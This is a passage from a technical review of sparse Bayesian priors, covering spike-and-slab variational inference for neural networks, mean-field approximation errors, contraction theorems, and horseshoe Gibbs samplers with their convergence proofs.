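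The on-off variable for each weight makes the variational approximation hard to fit with gradients. To switch a weight on with probability a, one draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and compares it with a threshold that depends on a. A tiny change in a nearly always leaves the result unchanged and occasionally flips it. The derivative of the result with respect to a is therefore zero almost everywhere, so it can't be used to decide whether to raise or lower a.

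In *Efficient Variational Inference for Sparse Deep Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, Bai, Song and Cheng get round this by using a soft version of the switch:

$$\tilde z=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta/T}},\qquad \eta=\log\frac{a}{1-a}+\log\frac{u}{1-u}$$

The soft switch lies between 0 and 1 and exceeds one half with probability a. As the temperature T approaches zero, it becomes the hard switch. Bai and colleagues use the hard switch to compute the network's output, which keeps the network sparse, and the soft one to compute the gradient. Suppose a = 0.2, u = 0.7 and T = 0.5, the lowest temperature they consider numerically stable. The hard switch is 0 and would stay at 0 until a reached 0.3. The soft switch is 0.25 and would rise to 0.38 if a increased to 0.25, so its gradient with respect to a is not zero.

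The drawback is that the gradient no longer matches the loss computed in the forward pass. For a weight that is off, the method takes the slope of the loss at zero and extrapolates it to the weight's full value. This works if the weight is small but can overshoot if it is large. *Adaptive Variational Bayesian Inference for Sparse Deep Neural Network*, a 2019 preprint, had already said that such relaxations need theoretical study. Bai and colleagues concede that the relaxation could invalidate their theorem. In a simple model, they found little difference between the relaxed and unrelaxed methods, and they conjecture that the relaxation does no harm.

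The unrelaxed method draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and sets the weight to the u-quantile of its distribution. An interval of u values gives a weight of exactly zero. This interval shrinks gradually as the inclusion probability a rises, and once u falls outside it, the weight moves smoothly away from zero. Bai and colleagues did not use this method for their networks because it is awkward to program in the standard packages.

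Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning through Input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks*, describe another method, which avoids sampling the switches. A hidden unit adds up many independent terms, so its total is roughly Gaussian, with a mean and variance that are smooth functions of a, m and s, and the method samples this total directly. The approximation is good when many uncertain weights feed the unit, but poor when a single large weight is as likely to be on as off, because the true total then has two peaks.

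### Two identical inputs

Suppose a regression has two identical inputs and needs exactly one of them. Both fit the data equally well, so the posterior puts probability one half on including only the first and one half on including only the second. A mean-field approximation cannot represent this because it treats the two inclusions as independent. If it gives each input an inclusion probability of one half, it puts a quarter of the probability on including neither and a quarter on including both. The alternative is to put all the probability on one input and ignore the other.

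The solution the optimiser selects depends on the data. The table gives the best mean-field approximation for two versions of the earlier regression example, now with a correlation of one. In the weak case, w = 0.1 and each input's inner product with the outputs is 4. In the strong case, w = 0.01 and the inner product is 6.

| Support | Weak, exact | Weak, mean-field | Strong, exact | Strong, mean-field |
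|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| First only | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Second only | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.46 | < 0.01 |
| Both | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

In the weak case the inclusion probabilities are almost right, at 0.50 instead of 0.52, but the joint probabilities are badly wrong. This affects predictions too. The combined effect of the two inputs has a mean of 1.6 and a standard deviation of 1.3 under the approximation, compared with 1.9 and 0.9 under the exact posterior. The error bars are too wide here, although mean-field approximations have a reputation for overconfidence.

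In the strong case, the approximation gives the first input an inclusion probability of 0.98 and the second 0.08, when both should be 0.53. A mirror-image solution that favours the second input scores equally well, so the optimiser's starting point determines which input a researcher would report as important. The mean combined effect is nearly right (3.0 compared with 3.1), so the mistake will not show up in predictions as long as the two inputs stay identical.

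This happens because the divergence averages log q − log p over q. It increases greatly when q puts probability where the posterior has almost none, but leaving out half of the posterior adds only log 2, or 0.69. In the strong case, "neither" has a posterior probability of 0.01, and splitting evenly would put far too much probability there.

Settling on one of the interchangeable copies of a neural network is a good thing, because averaging over them would be useless. A layer with 50 tanh units has 3 × 10^79 equivalent settings, and choosing one adds the logarithm of that number, about 183, to the divergence without changing any predictions. But the optimiser can also drop one of two different explanations of the data, which does lose information.

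### Putting some dependence back

One remedy is to average several mean-field distributions. Two components, one for each input, represent the posterior for identical inputs almost perfectly. *Adaptive mixture variational inference for spike-and-slab regression* (Li, Golub and Lu, 2026) proves a bound on the divergence. In the strong case above, the bound limits the divergence to 0.09 with two components, compared with 0.69 for the best single mean-field distribution.

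They tested the idea on simulated regressions with 80 data points and five real effects. Some inputs came in correlated groups of three, and only one input in each group had an effect. With ten inputs there are 1,024 supports, so they could compare each approximation with the exact posterior. For one group, the mean divergence fell from 0.38 to 0.09 at a correlation of 0.7 and from 0.69 to 0.34 at 0.9. Errors in the inclusion probabilities also fell on all 250 data sets with an exact reference.

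Mixtures help less as the problem gets harder. With two groups and a correlation of 0.99, they still put about 65% of the probability on the wrong supports of the grouped inputs. With 100 inputs, they had no clear advantage over a single component. Using K components can lower the best achievable divergence by at most log K, which is 2.3 for the ten components that Li and colleagues allowed. In a large network with many separate ambiguities, the number of components would have to grow exponentially with the number of ambiguities.

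Some methods give every weight a Gaussian value that exists even when the switch is off, and make that value independent of the switch. The objective then penalizes the value's departure from the prior even when the weight is zero. In the one-weight example, this adds 0.4 to the penalty of 3.1 and distorts the fit. When Li and colleagues compared the objectives with and without this extra penalty from a common starting point, the one without it gave a lower divergence on all 60 data sets.

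For neural networks, Hubin and Storvik allow the inclusion variables to depend on each other through a multivariate Gaussian, which can in principle represent "one or the other". *Sparsifying Bayesian neural networks with latent binary variables and normalizing flows* (2023) instead keeps the inclusion variables independent. As Høyheim and colleagues describe it, the method multiplies the means of all the weights leaving a unit by a shared random factor, and links these factors within a layer through a flexible distribution. It can therefore express "one or the other" by moving the mean of an included weight close to zero, but not by switching the weight off.

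In regression, *Theory and computation for structured variational inference* (2025) studies star-shaped families, which link one central coefficient to all the others. It bounds their error for a soft spike-and-slab prior, which does not produce exact zeros. None of these families can represent arbitrary dependence among the switches of a large network.

### The contraction theorem

Despite these losses, the approximation can learn a function almost as fast as the exact posterior. Chérief-Abdellatif (2019), in *Convergence Rates of Variational Inference in Sparse Deep Learning*, proved this for a posterior tempered by raising the likelihood to a power β below one. The prior is essentially Polson and Ročková's, with k fixed. The variational family allows any distribution over the supports of size k and gives each nonzero weight a uniform distribution on its own interval.

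Let q* be the best member of this family and σ² the noise variance. For networks with L layers, width N, p inputs and weights of size at most B, the theorem bounds the average squared error of networks drawn from q*:

$$\mathbb{E}\int\|f_\theta-f_0\|^2\,q^*(d\theta)\;\le\;\frac{2}{1-\beta}\,\min_{\theta}\|f_\theta-f_0\|^2+\frac{2}{1-\beta}\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\beta}\right)r_n$$

$$r_n=\frac{kL}{n}\log(BN)+\frac{2k}{n}\log(BLN)+\frac{k}{n}\log\left(7pL\max\left(\tfrac{n}{k},1\right)\right)$$

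The first term on the right is the error of the best sparse network, and the second is the additional error from estimating it. With Polson and Ročková's depth, width and sparsity, the two terms balance, and the squared error falls at the rate n^(−2α/(2α+p)) (log n)², the same near-minimax rate as for the exact posterior.

To see how large the constants are, suppose f₀ is itself a network with ten inputs, three layers of width 100 and 1,000 nonzero weights no larger than 2. With a million data points, r_n is 0.04. With β = 1/2 and unit noise, the bound on the squared error is 0.49. This bound is far from tight, but it is informative if the function varies by several units.

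Bai and colleagues proved a similar result for the ordinary posterior (β = 1) and the mean-field family with three numbers per weight. Their theorem does not require the user to choose k beforehand. They measure error by the Hellinger distance, which treats all large errors as about equally bad. They bound the squared error only after truncating the approximation.

Their proof shows how this can be compatible with the failure on identical inputs. It takes the best sparse network, sets a_j = 1 for its nonzero weights and a_j = 0 for all others, and puts a narrow Gaussian around each nonzero value. This distribution is in the family and scores well enough, so the optimum must score at least as well. The proof therefore needs only one support, and because a contraction rate concerns only the function, it doesn't matter whether the approximation has found one of two identical inputs or both.

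Li and colleagues prove a contraction rate for their variational mixtures in regression, but a single mean-field distribution already attains that rate. To prove that the mixtures also give the coefficients the right spread, they have to assume that the mixtures' divergence from the posterior goes to zero and that the posterior concentrates on a single support. The second assumption excludes cases with real uncertainty about the support.

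### The optimum and what training finds

Both network theorems describe the global optimum of the objective. Chérief-Abdellatif also bounds the error when training stops short of it. If the objective is G below its maximum on average, the bound grows by

$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{\beta(1-\beta)}\cdot\frac{G}{n}$$

With β = 1/2, unit noise and a million data points, a gap G of 10,000 between the objective's maximum and the value training reaches adds 0.08 to the bound, so training does not have to reach the maximum. But nobody can measure G, because the maximum is unknown, and the objective has many local optima. Chérief-Abdellatif leaves open whether any algorithm provably gets close enough.

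Bai and colleagues' experiment on the MNIST digits suggests that the shortfall can be huge. Their network has two hidden layers of 512 units and about 670,000 weights. The formula given with their theorem sets w to about 7 × 10⁻⁸, so the expected number of nonzero weights in the whole network is 0.05 under the prior. After training, the average inclusion probability was 5%, or about 34,000 weights. With that average, the divergence from the prior is at least 420,000, however the inclusion probabilities vary across the weights. An empty network, in which every weight is zero, has a divergence of practically zero. It gives each of the ten digits a probability of 1/10, so its log-likelihood over 60,000 images is −138,000.

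So if Bai and colleagues trained on the objective exactly as stated, the empty network scores far higher than the one they found. Their network recognised digits more accurately than the methods they compared it with, so it was a useful local optimum, but the theorem does not apply to it.

Jantre, Bhattacharya and Maiti (2023) encountered the same problem in *Spike-and-slab shrinkage priors for structurally sparse Bayesian neural networks*. Their theory also recommends a tiny inclusion probability, but they warn that values close to zero eliminate every unit in a layer. They avoid this by setting a free constant in the formula for the probability to 10⁻⁹. The result is roughly one divided by the number of units in the layer, so the theoretical part of the formula has practically no influence.

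### Sparse networks in practice

The early experiments were small. In 2020, Bai and colleagues generated 500 data points from a sparse network with 100 inputs and unit noise. Their method had a typical test error of 1.00, the lowest possible, compared with 1.53 for a dense variational network, and it picked the right inputs in all 30 repetitions. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 96% of the time. In a second test, with 3,000 data points and five relevant inputs out of 200, the method almost never selected an irrelevant input but missed 16% of the relevant ones. The inputs in both tests were independent, so nothing like the identical-inputs problem could arise.

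Hubin and Storvik published the computational procedure in a 2019 draft, and they say Bai and colleagues used it unchanged. Their later version also learns w and the slab variance in each layer from the data, instead of fixing them by a formula. Predictions can either average over networks drawn from q or use only the weights with an inclusion probability above one half, following Barbieri and Berger's rule. Hubin and Storvik report accuracy comparable to that of competing methods on images of digits and clothing and on speech sounds, with much sparser networks. On the small regression benchmarks of Arnstad and colleagues, though, the latent binary network predicted less accurately than samplers under the same prior.

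In an ordinary network, every input has to pass through all the hidden layers, even if its effect is linear. Høyheim and colleagues also connect the inputs directly to every layer, and the inclusion probabilities decide which connections survive. If the true relationship is linear, training can remove all the hidden units and leave a linear model. On MNIST, their network reached 97% accuracy with 935 weights. They compare this with the lottery-ticket method, which repeatedly prunes an ordinary network and retrains what is left, and reached 95% with about 1,300 weights. A network this small is also easier to interpret, because one can list the paths from each input to the output.

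Scattered zeros save memory but not much computing time, because the matrices keep their size. Jantre and colleagues therefore use one switch per hidden unit, which turns off all the unit's incoming weights together. In their 2023 work, they replaced the Gaussian slab of their earlier method with two alternatives, one based on the lasso and one on the horseshoe, that each have an additional random scale for each unit. The table gives results for the convolutional network LeNet-5, averaged over three runs. "Arithmetic" is the share of the dense network's operations that remain at prediction time.

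| Method | MNIST accuracy | Weights kept | Arithmetic | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Weights kept | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, ordinary training | 99.3% | 100% | 100% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Spike-and-slab, Gaussian slab | 98.7% | 6.2% | 15.1% | 87.2% | 6.5% | 14.2% |
| Spike-and-slab, horseshoe slab | 99.0% | 3.0% | 12.6% | 89.5% | 3.4% | 13.4% |
| Continuous prior with pruning threshold | 99.2% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 90.9% | 3.8% | 25.1% |

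The horseshoe slab improved on the Gaussian slab in every column. But the method in the last row, whose prior has no exact zeros, was more accurate than either on both data sets, with networks of similar size. On Fashion-MNIST it needed almost twice as much arithmetic as the horseshoe slab, so the choice depends on whether accuracy or speed matters more. These results don't support the idea that a prior needs exact zeros to produce a small, accurate network.

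*Neural Feature Governance* (Seunda Ekwe, Tenga Shako and Fokoué, 2026) starts from Jantre and colleagues' Gaussian-slab method and changes the rule for deciding which units to keep. It uses the inclusion probabilities in a layer to compute the most likely number of active units, then keeps that many, choosing those with the highest probabilities. This helps when units compete. If two units each have an inclusion probability of 0.45, the usual cut-off of one half drops both, while the new rule keeps one, because the probability of one active unit is 0.50 and the probability of none is only 0.30. On MNIST the method kept as few as 8% of the units. Like the variational approximation, the calculation treats the units as independent, so it cannot distinguish two units that replace each other from two that are both doubtful.

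## Continuous priors that pull weights towards zero

Variational methods keep the exact zeros and approximate the posterior. Researchers who prefer continuous priors instead replace the spike-and-slab prior with one that has an ordinary density, then sample the resulting posterior with an asymptotically exact method.

Continuous priors that pull weights towards zero fall into two families. Continuous spike-and-slab priors keep the mixture but widen the spike from a point to a narrow density, so each weight still has an on-off variable. Global–local priors give every weight a single density with a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, without an on-off variable. Most of the evidence on computation with these priors comes from linear regression.

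### A spike with some width

The simplest version is George and McCulloch's mixture of two Gaussians:

$$p(\theta_j)=(1-w)\,N(\theta_j;\,0,\,s_0^2)+w\,N(\theta_j;\,0,\,s_1^2)$$

where s₀ is small and s₁ is large. A moderately narrow spike gives nearly the same answers as a point mass. In the one-weight example with y = 4, a spike with standard deviation 0.1 lowers the inclusion probability only from 0.81 to 0.80.

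The usual method here is a Gibbs sampler, which updates one group of unknowns at a time by drawing it from its distribution given all the others. The coefficients are jointly Gaussian given the on-off variables, so the sampler draws all d of them together. It then draws each on-off variable separately, because these are independent given the coefficients. The number of coefficients never changes and none is ever exactly zero, so the sampler does not get stuck as it does with a point mass.

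This sampler can still become very slow. Suppose the prior probability of the slab is w = 0.1, the slab has standard deviation 1, and a weight sits one spike width from zero. The chance that the next draw switches the weight on is about 1 in 550 for a spike of width 0.01, and 1 in 5 million for a width of 10⁻⁶. Sun and colleagues' theorem on finding the right connections requires a width of about 10⁻¹⁸ in the example given earlier. At that width, the sampler would practically never switch a weight on. Summing over the two values of each on-off variable gives a smooth density that HMC can sample, but HMC must take steps no longer than about the width of the spike.

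Ročková and George's spike-and-slab lasso uses two Laplace densities instead. According to *Lasso Meets Horseshoe* (Bhadra, Datta and colleagues, 2017), Ročková and George found random searches through the supports inefficient even in moderate dimensions, and replaced them with a fast deterministic search for the posterior mode.

The ordinary Lasso corresponds to a single Laplace prior and pulls every estimate towards zero with the same force, whatever its size. With a mixture of two Laplace densities, the force is an average of their two rates, weighted by the probability that the coefficient came from each. With rates of 20 and 1 and a weight of w = 0.1 on the second density, the force is 19.9 at zero and 1.25 at θ = 0.5, so small effects are set to zero and larger ones change little. The posterior mode has exact zeros because the prior density has a kink at zero, even though the prior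 probability that a coefficient is exactly zero is 0. But the mode is a single estimate and does not show the spread of the posterior.

### The horseshoe

The horseshoe gives each coefficient a scale of its own and all of them a shared one. For noise with unit variance, it is

$$\theta_j\mid\lambda_j,\tau\sim N(0,\lambda_j^2\tau^2),\qquad \lambda_j\sim C^+(0,1),\qquad \tau\sim C^+(0,1)$$

where C⁺(0, 1) is the half-Cauchy distribution, with density (2/π)/(1 + x²) for positive x. Half of its draws are below 1, but about 6% exceed 10 and 0.6% exceed 100. The global scale τ pulls all the coefficients towards zero, and a large local scale λⱼ lets an individual coefficient escape.

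A shared scale alone would not be enough, because it shrinks real effects along with the noise. *Horseshoe Regularization for Machine Learning in Complex and Deep Models* (Bhadra, Datta and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the James–Stein estimator, which multiplies every observation by the same factor. Suppose that one of 100 coefficients is 10 and the rest are zero, and that each is observed once with noise of variance 1. The James–Stein factor is about one half, so the estimator halves the only real effect and still leaves half of the noise.

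Under the horseshoe, the posterior mean of a coefficient with one observation y is (1 − κ)y if its scales are known, where

$$\kappa_j=\frac{1}{1+\lambda_j^2\tau^2}$$

is the shrinkage factor, the share of the observation that the prior removes. With τ = 0.1, κ is 99% for λ = 1, one half for λ = 10 and 1% for λ = 100. The name of the prior comes from this factor. When τ = 1, the density of κ is proportional to κ^(−1/2)(1 − κ)^(−1/2), which is high near 0 and 1 and low in between, like a horseshoe.

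Since λ is unknown, the estimate uses the posterior mean of κ. The table compares the result for τ = 0.1 with that of the spike-and-slab prior from the one-weight example, which has w = 0.1 and a standard Gaussian slab.

| Observation y | Spike-and-slab: inclusion probability | Spike-and-slab: mean | Horseshoe: share kept | Horseshoe: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
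| 4 | 0.81 | 1.6 | 0.78 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 0.98 | 9.8 |

The share kept follows the inclusion probability closely. Bhadra and colleagues call it a "pseudo posterior inclusion probability" in their 2017 survey, and a common rule selects coefficients for which it exceeds one half. Under the horseshoe, the probability that a coefficient is nonzero is always one, so the share kept is not that probability. The means differ greatly at y = 10 because of the tails. The Gaussian slab halves every observation assigned to it, and a point mass combined with a heavy-tailed slab would avoid this, as the horseshoe does.

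### Variants of the horseshoe

Other global–local priors change how the density behaves near zero or far from it. Replacing the half-Cauchy distribution of λ by a half-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom gives the half-t(ν) priors, which include the horseshoe as the case ν = 1. Larger ν makes the tails lighter.

The regularised horseshoe, due to Piironen and Vehtari, limits how far a coefficient can escape. For unit noise, it replaces the variance λ²τ² by

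$$\left(\frac{1}{c^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda_j^2\tau^2}\right)^{-1}$$

where c is a constant. This is close to λ²τ² when λτ is much smaller than c and close to c² when it is much larger. With c = 1, τ = 0.1 and λ = 100, the prior removes half of an observation instead of 1%, like the Gaussian slab in the table. The change is meant for coefficients that the data barely determine, which the horseshoe's tails would allow to become enormous.

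The Dirichlet–Laplace prior randomly splits a total scale among d coefficients and gives each a Laplace density with its share as the scale. A parameter a controls how uneven the shares are. With a = 1/d, a few coefficients receive nearly all of the total.

| Prior | Density near zero | Tails | On-off variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussians | Finite peak | Gaussian | Yes |
| Spike-and-slab lasso | Finite peak with a kink | Exponential | Yes |
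| Horseshoe | Infinite, like log(1/θ) | Like 1/θ² | No |
| Half-t(ν) | Infinite, like log(1/θ) | Like 1/θ^(ν+1) | No |
| Regularised horseshoe | Infinite, like log(1/θ) | Gaussian, with width c | No |
| Dirichlet–Laplace | Infinite, like θ^(a−1) for a below 1 | Exponential | No |

### How the sampler works

Continuous priors can make computation easier because the posterior has a gradient, the number of coefficients is fixed, global–local priors need no search over which coefficients are nonzero, and the sampler can update all the coefficients together.

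Joint updating depends on the fact that a horseshoe coefficient is Gaussian once its scales are known. Given all the scales and the noise variance σ², the posterior of the coefficients in a regression is

$$\theta\sim N\!\left(A^{-1}X^\top y,\ \sigma^2A^{-1}\right),\qquad A=X^\top X+\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{1}{\lambda_j^2\tau^2}\right)$$

where the prior variances are now multiples of σ². The Gibbs sampler draws θ from this distribution, then draws the d local scales, which are independent of one another given θ, and then updates τ and σ². Drawing the coefficients together matters when inputs are correlated. If two coefficients have a posterior correlation of −0.99, an update of one with the other fixed can move it by only about 14% of its full spread.

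With a point-mass prior, the coefficients are also Gaussian once the support is known, but the random walks described earlier add, remove or swap only one input at a time. The horseshoe sampler redraws all d local scales in every step.

The local scales also let a coefficient leave the region near zero gradually. If a coefficient is only a millionth of τ, the next draw of its local scale still has about a 2.5% chance of exceeding 1. A coefficient the size of τ then has about a 1% chance of getting a local scale above 10. A two-Gaussian sampler with a spike of width 10⁻⁶ has to make the whole jump in one step, at odds of 1 in 5 million.

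The local scales are awkward to draw because the distribution of 1/λ² given θ is not standard. One option is rejection sampling. *Geometric ergodicity of Gibbs samplers for the Horseshoe and its regularized variants* (Bhattacharya, Khare and Pal, 2021) uses another, taken from earlier work. If ν has an inverse-gamma distribution, and λ² given ν has an inverse-gamma distribution that depends on ν, then λ is half-Cauchy. The sampler then makes 2d standard draws instead of d non-standard ones. With either method, the work grows only linearly with d, so this step is minor compared with drawing the coefficients.

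### Cost in large regressions

The standard way to draw θ factorises the d × d matrix A, which takes on the order of d³ operations in every step. Bhattacharya, Chakraborty and Mallick (2015), in *Fast sampling with Gaussian scale-mixture priors in high-dimensional regression*, replaced this with a method whose cost grows linearly in d. With unit noise and D the diagonal matrix of prior variances, it works as follows:

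1. Draw coefficients u from the prior N(0, D), and noise δ from N(0, I).
2. Compute the artificial outputs v = Xu + δ that these coefficients would have produced.
3. Solve (XDXᵀ + I)z = y − v for z.
4. Return θ = u + DXᵀz.

The last step corrects the draw from the prior by the difference between the real and the artificial outputs, and the result has exactly the required distribution. The third step solves only an n × n system. Most of the computation goes into forming XDXᵀ, which takes about n²d operations. With n = 100, the new method took about as long as the old one at d = 500 and was over 250 times faster at d = 5,000.

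Before *Bayes Shrinkage at GWAS scale* (Johndrow, Orenstein and Bhattacharya, 2017), horseshoe samplers had handled only about 10,000 coefficients. The global scale τ mixed poorly, so Johndrow and colleagues updated it jointly with θ and σ². They also reduced the computation in each step by leaving out of the matrix XDXᵀ every coefficient whose prior variance falls below a threshold. The sampler still draws values for these coefficients, and they can re-enter the matrix in the next step.

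Thresholding makes the sampler approximate, with a bias that shrinks as the threshold is lowered. A test with 1,000 data points and 10,000 coefficients compared the posterior variances of 100 coefficients with those from the exact sampler. The correlation was 0.39 for a threshold of 10⁻², 0.78 for 10⁻³ and 0.99 for 10⁻⁴. The estimated means agreed well even at 10⁻², so checking only the means would not have revealed the errors in the variances.

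They then used the sampler to find which of 98,385 genetic variants are associated with the time maize takes to produce silk, using data from 2,267 lines. An exact step takes about 5 × 10¹¹ multiplications, while an approximate step takes about 2 × 10⁸ if no more than about 300 coefficients pass the threshold. They ran 30,000 steps and discarded the first 5,000. The remaining steps were equivalent to about 4,500 independent draws for the median quantity they tracked and about 900 for the worst. At the reported speeds, the run would have taken around five hours.

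*Coupling-based convergence assessment of some Gibbs samplers for high-dimensional Bayesian regression* (Biswas, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2021) studies how many steps such a sampler needs before its draws are usable. The method runs two copies of the sampler from independent starting points, with one copy a fixed number of steps ahead. The copies share random numbers so that they can become identical and then stay identical. The probability that they still differ at a given step bounds how much the sampler's distribution can still be changing, and the sum of these bounds limits its distance from the posterior.

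On the same maize data, 100 pairs of chains indicated that fewer than 1,000 steps are enough. On a smaller data set, with 71 observations of vitamin production in bacteria and 4,088 genetic variables, fewer than 500 were enough. One step of a coupled pair took about 60 seconds on a laptop for the maize data, so running the usual 10,000 or 100,000 steps would have taken weeks or months with no benefit.

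Three details qualify this result:

- The prior was half-t(2), not the horseshoe. In simulations, even a small increase of ν above 1 shortened the meeting times by orders of magnitude. The estimation error was similar for all ν between 1 and 2, but values of 4 or more could increase it.
- Biswas and colleagues could not prove that the coupling they used has a finite average meeting time, although they proved it for close variants that behaved similarly.
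- An estimate from 100 pairs can miss a rare pair that takes far longer to meet.

Continuous spike-and-slab priors can need even less computation per step. Biswas, Mackey and Meng's Scalable Spike-and-Slab sampler of 2022 uses the two-Gaussian prior, under which each prior variance can take only two values. The sampler therefore only has to update the matrix XDXᵀ for the inputs whose on-off variables have switched since the previous step. Each step takes about n² multiplications per switched input, plus nd. If 40 inputs switched in a step on data of the maize size, the step would take about 4 × 10⁸ multiplications, with no threshold and no approximation. An exact horseshoe sampler cannot use this shortcut because all its local scales change in every step, so here the on-off variables that continuous priors were supposed to eliminate make the computation faster.

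A random walk over supports with exact zeros can also take little computation. In Yang and colleagues' largest simulations, with 1,000 data points and 5,000 inputs, one proposal takes roughly 10,000 multiplications if the current support has ten inputs. With independent inputs, the walks agreed within 100,000 proposals, or about 10⁹ multiplications. One exact horseshoe step on the same data takes about 5 × 10⁹.

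The horseshoe's practical advantage is clearer with correlated inputs. Yang and colleagues' walks struggled with even mild correlation when data were scarce. Johndrow and colleagues simulated the horseshoe with a correlation of 0.9, 1,000 to 5,000 data points and 10,000 to 50,000 coefficients. They found about as many effective draws per step as with independent inputs, and the number did not fall as d grew. But they judged each chain by its own history, which would miss any peak the chain never visited, whereas Yang and colleagues compared six walks with one another. The simulations also used different sample sizes, so they do not settle which prior is easier to sample.

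### What the convergence proofs establish

Several papers prove that horseshoe samplers are geometrically ergodic. This means that the distance between the sampler's distribution after m steps and the posterior is at most

$$C\,\gamma^m\qquad\text{with }\gamma<1$$

where C depends on the starting point. As Bhattacharya, Khare and Pal explain, the property is the standard way to justify the error bars that users attach to averages over a chain. Without such a justification, a reported posterior mean comes with no reliable statement of its simulation error.

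A geometrically ergodic sampler can still be slow, because γ can depend on d. Shrinking the bound by a factor of 100 takes about 460 steps if γ = 0.99, but about 4.6 billion if γ = 1 − 10⁻⁹. In Biswas and colleagues' proof, γ approaches one exponentially fast as d grows, so the proof gives no useful guarantee for 100,000 coefficients, where their experiments look so good.

Successive proofs have mainly weakened the conditions on the scales. When there are more coefficients than data points, Johndrow and colleagues need an upper limit on the local scales as well as limits on τ. Biswas and colleagues removed the limit on the local scales. Bhattacharya, Khare and Pal also replaced the upper limit on τ with a mild condition on the tail of its prior, but kept a lower limit. For the regularised horseshoe, they need no limits on τ or the local scales.

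The newest proof is from Hamura (2025), in *Geometric Ergodicity of Gibbs Algorithms for a Normal Model*, and it replaces the lower limit on τ by a condition on its prior near zero. The prior density of τ² is proportional to

$$\frac{(\tau^2)^{a-1}}{(c+\tau^2)^{a+b}}$$

and the theorem requires a to be larger than about 0.19d, apart from some excluded values. The standard half-Cauchy prior has a = 1/2, so the theorem covers it for at most two coefficients. With 100,000 coefficients, a would have to be about 19,300, which makes values of τ² far below c practically impossible. The proof also inverts XᵀX, which is possible only if there are at least as many data points as coefficients. For other samplers, which rely on rejection sampling, Hamura proves geometric ergodicity without the condition on a.

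### Several peaks and steep slopes

The posterior can have more than one peak even under a continuous prior. Biswas and colleagues illustrate this with three inputs and two data points, both with output 1. The first input is 1 for both data points, the second input is 1 only for the first data point, and the third input is 1 only for the second data point. The first coefficient alone can fit the outputs, and so can the other two together. Under a half-t(2) prior, the posterior of the first coefficient has two peaks, one for each way of fitting the outputs.

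The same happens on real data. Johndrow and colleagues found that, among the nine maize variants with the largest estimated effects, most had posteriors with two peaks, one of them at zero. In a simulation, an older horseshoe sampler got stuck at zero after a few thousand steps, while their own sampler kept moving between the two peaks. Across their simulations, the older sampler's median squared error was about twice as large. The two peaks are the continuous version of an inclusion probability between zero and one, so any prior that preserves this uncertainty will also make it hard to move between the peaks.

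The puzzle with 30 data points and two separate solutions of ten inputs remains hard for the same reason. Every point on the straight line between the two solutions fits the data perfectly, but in the middle twenty coefficients are far from zero instead of ten, which a sparse prior makes very improbable. Updating the coefficients jointly does not help, because the current local scales hold the other solution's ten coefficients near zero.

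The gradient is also of limited use because it explodes near zero, as Bierkens and colleagues pointed out. With τ = 1, the slope of the log density is about 145 at θ = 0.001 and about 72,000 at θ = 10⁻⁶. Biswas and colleagues warn that such steep slopes can make the numerical steps of HMC unstable.

The tails cause a second problem when d exceeds n. In the example with three inputs, raising the first coefficient and lowering the other two by the same amount leaves the fit unchanged, so only the prior limits how far the coefficients can move in that direction. The horseshoe's tails fall so slowly that HMC is not geometrically ergodic in this case. The regularised horseshoe has Gaussian tails, which removes this obstacle, and Piironen and Vehtari sample it with HMC. But Bhattacharya, Khare and Pal say it is unclear whether the known conditions for geometric ergodicity apply to that chain.

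According to Biswas and colleagues, the infinite peak and heavy tails make sampling hard but also account for the horseshoe's statistical performance. The Gibbs sampler can handle both because it never uses the gradient of this density. It relies instead on the coefficients being Gaussian given their scales, which is true in linear regression but not for a neural network's hidden-layer weights.

### Comparison with provably fast spike-and-slab sampling

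In their 2019 review, Bhadra and colleagues describe exploring a full spike-and-slab posterior as extremely computationally demanding, and cite a comparison by Li and Pati (2017) in which posteriors under global–local priors were considerably easier to sample. Theoretical results now favor spike-and-slab priors, which have the polynomial time bounds described earlier. Those bounds hold when the inputs are nearly uncorrelated or one support dominates the posterior.

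The proofs for the horseshoe make almost no assumptions about the outputs or the correlations between inputs, but they don't give a usable convergence rate. Biswas and colleagues noted in 2021 that, for spike-and-slab priors, Yang and colleagues and Atchadé had linked fast mixing to the posterior's concentration around the truth, and called for similar work on continuous shrinkage priors. Neither kind of prior has a useful time bound when inputs are strongly correlated, so in that setting the case for the horseshoe rests on how its chains have behaved in simulations and on a few real data sets.

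## Horseshoe and related priors in neural networks

The horseshoe's Gibbs sampler does not carry over to a network's hidden-layer weights, so most researchers who put horseshoe priors on networks chose variational inference instead.

### One scale per hidden unit

*Model Selection in Bayesian Neural Networks via Horseshoe Priors* (Ghosh and Doshi-Velez, 2017) aims to let the data determine how many hidden units a network uses. Extra units harm a Bayesian network with a Gaussian prior because a small data set leaves their weights uncertain, and that uncertainty carries over into the predictions. On 20 noisy points from a cubic curve, the Gaussian network got steadily worse as its hidden layer grew to 1,000 units, while the horseshoe network got only slightly worse.

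Their prior gives one local scale to each unit. If w_u is the vector of all weights entering unit u, including its constant, then

$$w_u\mid\lambda_u,\tau\sim N(0,\lambda_u^2\tau^2 I),\qquad \lambda_u\sim C^+(0,b_0),\qquad \tau\sim C^+(0,b_g)$$

with a separate τ for each layer. In regression every coefficient has its own λ, but here all the weights into a unit share one. When λ_uτ is tiny, all of them are close to zero and the unit contributes almost nothing. The output layer has an ordinary Gaussian prior, because the task fixes the number of outputs.

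Other groups of weights can also share a scale. In *Interpretable Outcome Prediction with Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks in Intensive Care*, Overweg, Popkes and colleagues (2019) gave the weights leaving each input a shared scale, so that the network could drop whole clinical measurements when predicting whether a patient would die.

### Separating the weights from their scales

Under this prior, the scale s = λ_uτ sets the typical size of a unit's weights. If s is 0.001, the weights mostly lie within a few thousandths of zero, and if s is 1, they mostly lie between −3 and 3. The joint distribution of the weights and the scale is therefore shaped like a funnel, and a sampler with steps short enough for the narrow end takes thousands of steps to cross the wide end.

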